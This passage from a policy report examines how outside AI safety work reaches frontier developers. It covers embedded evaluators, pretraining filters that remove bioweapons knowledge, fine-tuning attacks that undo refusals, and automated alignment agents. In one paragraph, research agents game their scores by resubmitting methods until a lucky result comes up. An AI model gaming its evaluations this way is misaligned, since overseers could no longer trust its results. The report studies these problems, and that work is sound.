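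OpenAI moved more slowly and amid a dispute. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's job harder because employees know where to look for problems.

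On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, including Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, incidents and safety practices | May publish without approval, with limited redactions |
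| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Needs OpenAI's written confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results on internal-only models |
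| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI describes this as deep access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and copies of models saved partway through training. Each assessor's access depends on its agreement.

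Critics say the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

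Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. That may happen, but the critics are right about the present terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce does have other safeguards. It takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

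By December 2026 the work at OpenAI had barely begun. The main public result of deep access so far comes from Anthropic, where METR spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate nearly as well, because it draws on models Anthropic hadn't released. But thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the trend, and METR said the redactions covered some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk. The investigation started before the October agreement, so it isn't a clean test of that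 agreement's promise of limited redactions.

### Who works on training

Of the seven bodies discussed first, only Apollo is documented as having helped develop a training method for a frontier developer's models, and the method was OpenAI's. UK AISI, CAISI and METR mostly find flaws in models, safeguards or arguments. UK AISI and the Frontier Model Forum also fund outside research, which may produce methods that somebody else must develop further. People trained by MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program can bring methods to developers, but counts of those people don't show whether that happened. In none of the cases above did a developer train a released model with a method that an outside body had developed on its own.

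Embedding could change this, since an evaluator who can see training data and grading rules may notice what causes a problem. It also creates a conflict of interest, because if METR designed a change to Anthropic's training and later assessed the resulting model, it would be judging its own work. An evaluator that wants to stay independent therefore has good reason to report problems without designing the fixes.

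Goodfire has made the opposite choice and will use its tools to watch OpenAI's training runs, trace unwanted behaviour to its source and help correct it. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and in that respect Goodfire is more like a Fraunhofer institute working on a client's problem than an auditor. It is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose agreed task includes improving how models are trained. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. To document a transfer, it would have to identify the change and the model OpenAI trained with it, and report how the model behaved with and without the change. OpenAI would also have to confirm the account.

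## Would a dedicated body help AI safety research reach developers?

A new body would be worth having if it could remove whatever keeps outside safety methods from reaching frontier models. Following one method towards use may be the easiest way to identify those obstacles. Filtering hazardous material out of training data is a good example because outside researchers and a frontier developer both published experiments on it in August 2025.

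### Filtering hazardous text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Developers commonly deal with dangerous knowledge later, by training the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it a little more, and this fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Filtering removes the dangerous text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it.

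*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research lab), UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Their software searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This step cleared about 92% of the documents and took very little computation. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then classified the rest. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the model and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

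They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One training run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the computing for all the pretraining cost $476,000 under contract.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, strict filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, which is no better than guessing. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. Filtering also remained effective through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text, while earlier safeguards usually failed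 within several hundred.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool gives it, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied this way. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour, so it is unlikely to stop a model from lying. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse.

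Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's experiment, which also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Filtering reduced a medium-sized model's score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork:

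(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The same calculation, using the full set of questions, gives 46% for the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models, data and questions differed too much for a fair comparison.

One of Anthropic's results shows why it helps to test on real training data. The company first compared its classifiers on AI-written documents, and a large model given written instructions did best. But when Anthropic added that classifier as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text had slightly more harmful knowledge than without the check. An outsider with only the AI-written documents would probably have recommended the wrong filter.

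### What a developer still needs

| Need | What public research offers | Who could do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at larger scale | Results for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters | Outsiders, if they have the computing |
| Proof that useful skills survive | Standard tests, with little or no loss | Outsiders can write harder tests, but the developer must run them on its own models |
| Engineering to fit the company's data | Open code for English text | The developer, or outsiders with inside access |
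| A reason to bother | Resistance to tampering in open-weight models | Customers, governments or the company itself |

**Scale.** A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 280 times as much computing as one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, or some 4.3 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, training one filtered and one unfiltered model would cost about $17 million in total, and both would still be smaller than a frontier model. Researchers could instead train a series of smaller models and project the trend. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but its largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

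Checking whether filtering harms useful skills is harder than the general tests suggest. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered fewer than half the questions correctly on a broad exam of school and university subjects, so we can't tell from them whether filtering would make a much better model less useful to a vaccine researcher. A biologist could write suitable tests without access to a developer.

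The filter needs little computing, at most 0.83% of what training used in the versions tested. About 70% of that went on building the filter, which a developer does once. Scanning the text took about 0.25% as much computing as training, and this share falls as models grow, because a larger model takes more computing to train on each token while the filter's work stays the same. The engineering is harder, because a frontier developer has to handle many languages and perhaps images too. If the filter removes too much, the company may find out only after an expensive training run.

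A company's incentive to filter training data depends on how it releases its models. If it keeps a model on its own servers, it can screen requests and answers, so filtering adds less. If it publishes an open-weight model, it loses that control, but most of the benefit of making the model resist tampering goes to the public rather than the company.

### Developers that already filter

OpenAI reports using this method for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It says it reused filters from GPT-4o to filter out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so OpenAI had these filters well before *Deep Ignorance* appeared.

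Other statements are vaguer. OpenAI mentions classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of GPT-5's training data. Anthropic refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither description identifies a filter for weapons knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues don't say that any released Claude model uses their filter. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness in hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training, but that could mean something other than filtering.

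O'Brien and colleagues complain that no developer that mentions filtering has given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it judged the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether *Deep Ignorance* has changed any developer's filter. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the paper, later worked at OpenAI and may have brought knowledge of the work with him, but there is no public record that he did.

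### Four designs for the job

University hubs like those of the CTSA programme would give safety researchers access to engineers, statisticians and some computing. A doctoral student with an idea for a better filter could get help training small models and attacking them. Open-weight models are good enough for this work, and a hub could easily provide the computing, since each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Putting a good result into practice would be harder. CTSA hubs have hospitals where doctors can use what researchers learn, but universities don't train frontier models. A hub would therefore probably help researchers write better papers without doing much to get their results to developers.

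A public laboratory like NCATS's could choose promising methods and run the expensive tests itself. To test filtering, it could pay for the $17 million comparison, try several languages, and have biologists check what the filtered model can no longer do. A budget like that of NCATS's laboratories would cover a few projects of this size a year. The laboratory would need a large computing cluster, tight security, and engineers whom developers would also want to hire.

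The laboratory would most likely fail by spending millions on a question that developers had already answered in private. Because Selecta gave its gene therapy away, NCATS knew the company had abandoned it, but AI developers seldom announce which methods they have tried and dropped. The laboratory could borrow Congress's rule for rare-disease trials by publishing its plans and giving companies time to object that they already have the answer, though a developer could stay silent.

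A contract institute on Fraunhofer's model would adapt a filter to a company's data for a fee. The client could supply the computing, but the institute's engineers would need to see its training data and code. Frontier developers guard both and can afford their own engineers. They are also so few that losing one as a client could ruin the institute. Smaller companies that release open-weight models are more promising clients because they have more use for filtering and probably fewer safety staff. But a client might keep the results secret, and other companies would then learn nothing.

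A shared centre with paying members, as in Manufacturing USA, suits filtering better than it suits most AI research, because companies have little reason to compete over who removes weapons information best, whereas they do compete over whose models write better code. Members could pool lists of terms, experts' labels and tests. The centre would need either some computing power and samples of members' data, or members willing to run the shared filter themselves and report the results.

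Such a centre would probably struggle to get members to share anything valuable or pay their part. Members paid for little of the work at the American manufacturing institutes. AI developers are richer, but each would still gain by letting the others pay. An open-weight developer outside the centre could also ignore its filter.

The public laboratory looks like the best fit for filtering, because the largest gap in the public evidence is at a scale that universities and non-profits can't afford. But it couldn't put a filter into a company's training run. A members' centre would be better placed to do that, if its members wanted to.

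### The case for a new body

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, says in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that cost and time keep most academic and non-profit groups out of this research. Companies can afford it, she says, but they hide the details of pretraining because of competition and copyright. EleutherAI has wanted to study how filtering works at larger scales but has lacked the computing power. Public money could pay for that computing power, and other developers could use the published results.

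Some of this work also has no obvious commercial owner. Collins's argument about tools that every drug company could use applies equally to a public test of whether filtered models resist tampering.

More money for testing may not be enough, though. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still supply the missing knowledge. He thinks a real solution depends more on new science than on scaling up known techniques. If he is right, grants for basic research would do more for this problem than a body that carries finished methods to companies. O'Brien also sees a lot of easy progress left in pretraining research, and a public laboratory could help test the resulting ideas.

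Developers' own safety work has gaps too. After investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. This supports having outsiders look for problems, but is weaker evidence that outsiders would be better at fixing them.

In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an international "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers and engineers together to do safety research on a larger scale. That goal is somewhat different from getting existing research into use.

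### Developers as their own translators

Filtering provides the first argument against a new body. OpenAI had a working filter before outsiders published their best evidence, and Anthropic ran its own experiment at about the same time. A handful of companies employ people who can read a paper, test the idea on an internal model and put it into training. In medicine, the researchers, the drug company and the doctors who use the drug are usually in different organizations, so an intermediary has much more to do.

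Another objection is that a public laboratory might spend a year testing a method on a model that developers had already replaced. This delay is a serious problem for a fix tied to one model's quirks, but it matters less for filtering, since OpenAI was able to reuse GPT-4o's filters more than a year later.

Developers are also starting to automate this work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using the company's models to research how to supervise AI systems smarter than people. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information, and asked them to find training methods that would reduce each one.

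Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the score to plan the next attempt. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The researchers combined several tests with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that fails on one of them. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

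The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human proposal on every one. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

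The comparison favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck will have raised it somewhat. The researchers earned $150 an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs.

In a second comparison, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so for problems like these, a body that supplied developers with more ideas would add little.

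But the agents relied heavily on published research. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one known technique. In a single trial run without the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Outside research can evidently reach a developer's experiments through agents that read the papers, with no institution in between. The team has also published its code, so a university could use the same approach on small models. That would make promising methods cheaper to find and leave testing on large models as the main obstacle.

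The study also included a trial on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result may overstate the improvement because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same score, which covers only the ten problems. An outside group could not have run this trial without Anthropic's help.

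These agents need a problem that someone has already defined and that can be measured quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure is unknown, and that failures which appear only over days of work would take far longer to study. Filtering is also hard to test in a 30-minute experiment, because its effect shows up only after a new model is pretrained. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. The study therefore weakens the case for a body that fixes known, measurable faults, but it weakens the case for one that runs expensive pretraining experiments much less.

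### Laws as a reason to adopt

None of the four designs would give a developer a reason to use a method it could ignore, but law might. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure and calls for safety measures to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. An open-weight developer that wants to rely on the code therefore has some reason to look at *Deep Ignorance*.

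The strength of that reason depends on what regulators accept. A developer that can comply by saying it filters can use a weak filter, but one that has to show how its model performs after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text has reason to pay for a better one. Similarly, laws that require outside audits would create demand for methods that improve a model's resistance to attack if auditors measured that resistance. If auditors only checked whether a company followed its own policy, the laws would instead create work for lawyers and record-keepers.

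A public laboratory could design and validate such a test without seeing any company's training code. This can be slow, as NCATS's long effort to get the FDA to recognize its tissue chips shows. The laboratory would also have to update the test as attacks improved, or developers would train their models to pass the old version.

Disclosure rules could help sooner than a dedicated body. The EU already requires developers to publish a summary of the content they train on, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. Regulators could also ask developers what hazardous material they removed from their training data, how much they removed, and how they tested the result. A public laboratory could then choose methods that developers had not tried, and outsiders could see whether a published method had changed what developers do.
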